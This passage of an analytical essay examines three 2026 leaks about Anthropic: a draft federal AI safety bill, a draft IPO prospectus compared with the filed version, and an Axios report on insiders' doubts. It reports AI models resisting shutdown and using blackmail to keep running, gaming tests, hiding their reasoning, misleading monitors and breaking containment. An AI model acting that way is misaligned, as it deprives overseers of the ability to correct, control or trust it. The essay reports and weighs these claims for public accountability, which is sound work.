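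| Did it expose a gap between public and private positions? | Yes, on when to block a model and when to override state law | Very little | Possibly, on how well the companies control their models |
| Did it cause a correction or disclosure? | Yes, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state law | No, publication was already due | Brief statements from both companies |

### Anthropic's draft bill

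Politico, citing three people with knowledge of the effort, reported on 16 October that Anthropic had quietly pitched its AI safety bill to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

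This was a proposed legal threshold for government action against any company, not one of Anthropic's internal capability thresholds, which a model can cross long before anyone is in imminent danger. The two also cover different risks. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of research, but faster research is not among the three dangers in the draft.

The figures weren't secret either. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had taken them from California law. But California's SB 53 uses them to define the risks that companies must assess and report, whereas the draft would use them to limit when the government can stop a model. A high figure does more harm in the draft, because a judge who has to wait for an imminent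 danger may act too late, while reporting a remote one puts little burden on a company.

The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers would instead have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it.

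Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. His objections appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. By Calvin's reading, the head of the agency would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would owe that explanation no deference. The court would then be required to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin also read one clause as an attempt to stop states from suspending dangerous models themselves. At the time, eight states were suing OpenAI and asking for a halt to its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

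Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical of the bill. He called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had, but thought it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer. He also gave the best defence of the weak emergency powers in Anthropic's bill: a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse strong ones. Anthropic had some reason to worry about this after the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. Unless the government licensed evaluators, Bullock expected them to compete for business by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

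The leak did expose a gap between the October draft and Anthropic's public position. In June, Anthropic had proposed that governments be able to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A risk can be significant without being imminent. If tests suggested a one-in-ten chance that a model would escape control within the next year, officials could plausibly have acted under the June wording, but a judge applying the October draft might well have refused.

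Anthropic had also written in June that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed this test and so should not have overridden any state law. He seems to be right that it failed, at least on the power to block models. Cimino answered that the draft translated the June ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. It is odd for a company to open by asking for less than it has already requested in public, even though lobbyists often open with less than they would like.

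Anthropic's position shifted within days. On the day of the report, a spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Cimino then agreed that the draft could be improved. He promised to clarify that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He thought it was probably time to re-examine the casualty and damage figures too, but he didn't commit to changing them. He also said the draft already went beyond the June ideas by letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model and by requiring companies to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. If he is right about the reporting requirement, the draft would have made OpenAI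 report the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not.

Later that month, after Calvin included the bill in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, Dario Amodei replied publicly that the company's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed the list. He counted among those decisions its support for SB 53, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger, and his own call in June for a government power to block releases. He accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. According to thezvi, he put the draft bill among three that "could have been handled better", which doesn't show whether he thought the blocking threshold was wrong. On 5 November the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still described the text as an early, private draft with the original threshold.

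### The prospectus before and after filing

Outsiders can rarely compare a leaked corporate document with an official version, but they could with Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to investors before it sells them shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the commission requires a company to publish its filing and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

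Reuters described the draft on 28 September, when copies were circulating among investors. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, so readers had to rely on press reports until Anthropic published its filing on 26 October. Below, quotations from the draft come from the Hindustan Times article, and quotations from the filing come from CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

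| Subject | Draft, as reported in September | Filing of 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | The same words |
| Self-preservation | Models could "resist shutdown" and behave in ways "resembling blackmail" | Models could "resist shutdown" and use "blackmail" to keep themselves running |
| Limits of safety tests | Models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation" | The ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at hiding their aims |
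| Length of the risk section | About 80 of 261 pages | 93 of 335 pages |

The leak was largely accurate. The most striking phrase appears word for word in both documents, and the other passages match closely in substance. Small differences in the news reports are weak evidence against it, since "blackmail" in October could be a reporter's shortened quotation of "resembling blackmail". The page counts may also cover different parts of the two documents.

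The early coverage was less reliable about emphasis, and its headlines suggested that the filing gave much stronger warnings than it did. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described all 80 pages as being about risks from the technology. Much of a risk section is about ordinary business, and Anthropic's draft also warned that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. The section is still unusually long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that it runs to about 69,800 words in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), a close reading of the filing, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

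The leaked financial figures also reflected only one point in time. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reported commitments of $518 billion for computing and infrastructure. In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic put its total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review. The two figures may cover different kinds of commitment, and Anthropic had signed or changed several large computing deals between May and October. National Law Review also found that the table of obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, in five later ones and in the October filing. The $518 billion figure therefore probably came from elsewhere in the document, and readers of the September reports could not see what it included.

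The draft prospectus revealed little about safety that Anthropic had not already made public. Amodei had previously put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far blunter than anything quoted from the draft. The sentence about models noticing tests is the most useful to an auditor, because in it Anthropic conceded to investors what METR had told it in March about its alignment assessment. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so a statement that something "could" happen is weak evidence that anyone at the company expects it. The draft gave no figure for spending on safety.

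Nobody has publicly said who gave the draft to reporters. An investor might have wanted to lower the price, or someone might have wanted attention for the offering. The motive matters less than usual because the official text came out anyway, which also means the leak can't be credited with the disclosure.

### The insiders' account in Axios

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

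The sources' two main technical worries were that reinforcement learning may teach an advanced model to game its tests or get around its restrictions, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Some models had produced misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors, and in some tests the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

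Testimony like this is much harder to check than a document. Anthropic could confirm that the draft bill was genuine, and critics could argue over a particular clause, but there is no original to compare with the Axios account. Axios may have checked what jobs its sources do, which models they have used, and whether they saw a test go wrong or only heard about it, but its readers can't. If ten people learned of one alarming test from the same colleague, they are reporting only one observation.

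The number of sources doesn't show how common the view is either. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so two dozen people are about half a percent of its staff. The share would be much higher among the few who work directly with the strongest models, whose opinion is the one that counts. The phrase "familiar with internal discussions" could also describe former employees, investors or advisers.

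Parts of the account fit what the public already knew. An Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the company's internal models were clearly ahead of its public ones. The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's cancelled Astra release had already shown models overstepping their limits. These events make the insiders' worries credible, but they don't show that a model has been impossible to control in a test. To verify that, an auditor would need the model's name, the date and the logs. IBTimes UK also quotes a researcher's prediction that much smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which no log could confirm yet.

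Neither company's reported reply confirmed or denied the central claim. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic's first point is a fair criticism of the internal-only option, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* repeats a more concrete detail from the Axios report, that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Dated training records could confirm the delay.

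If the insiders are right, there is a gap between what the companies tell the public and what their staff believe. The gap may be narrower than it looks, since Anthropic told investors in October that its models were getting better at concealing their aims, and Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. But the public had no sense of how many people inside the companies had lost confidence in the strongest models, and the Axios report gives only a rough idea.

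Unnamed sources can still reveal things that no document contains, because employees often keep their doubts out of writing. They also have reason to stay anonymous after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. In a congressional hearing, members could ask each witness which model misbehaved, in which test, and whether the witness was there.

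### The costs of leaking

Partial quotation did the clearest damage. Mother Jones concluded from Politico's description of the bill that the government "would not be able to regulate" a model that might kill only a few people. The threshold applied to blocking a model, and the bill also required developers to test their models, publish reports and disclose incidents, whether or not a model came near that threshold. Cimino added that companies would remain liable for harm and that the government would keep its national security powers and export controls. The assurance about government powers seems to conflict with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model. Readers could look for the answer in the full copy of the bill that was circulating. They could not check the Axios account in the same way, and the Business Today headline turned the view of some insiders into the quoted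 demand to "stop training new models".

The three leaks gave little help to rivals or attackers. The bill contained no technical information. Competitors learned from the prospectus how much computing Anthropic had committed to buy and how heavily it relied on two customers. That might help them in negotiations, but they learned it only four weeks earlier than they would have from the filing. The Axios account could encourage a thief by suggesting that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, but nothing reported in it would help anyone steal a model or copy its training. A leak of security settings or of transcripts showing what monitors miss would be far more dangerous, and a company can't know in advance which kind of information will leak.

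Fear of future leaks may do more harm than these leaks did. In its filing, Anthropic listed the risk that outsiders could pressure employees into sharing sensitive data. The natural response is to let fewer people see sensitive documents, but that also leaves fewer potential internal critics. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to share the full text of each risk report with at least 200 employees, and each leak of a confidential document to the press makes that promise harder to keep. Companies may also put less in writing, which would leave later auditors with fewer records to examine.

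None of the three leaks disclosed an internal capability threshold, such as the pass mark for a biology test. The leaked Meta rules didn't either, and no other leak appears to have done so by early December 2026. Staff may think such details are too dangerous to pass on, or journalists may find them too technical to print. In some cases there may be no number to leak, because the company hasn't fixed its tests in advance. The closest public figure is METR's 1.97 for Anthropic's research speed, which came from an authorised review.
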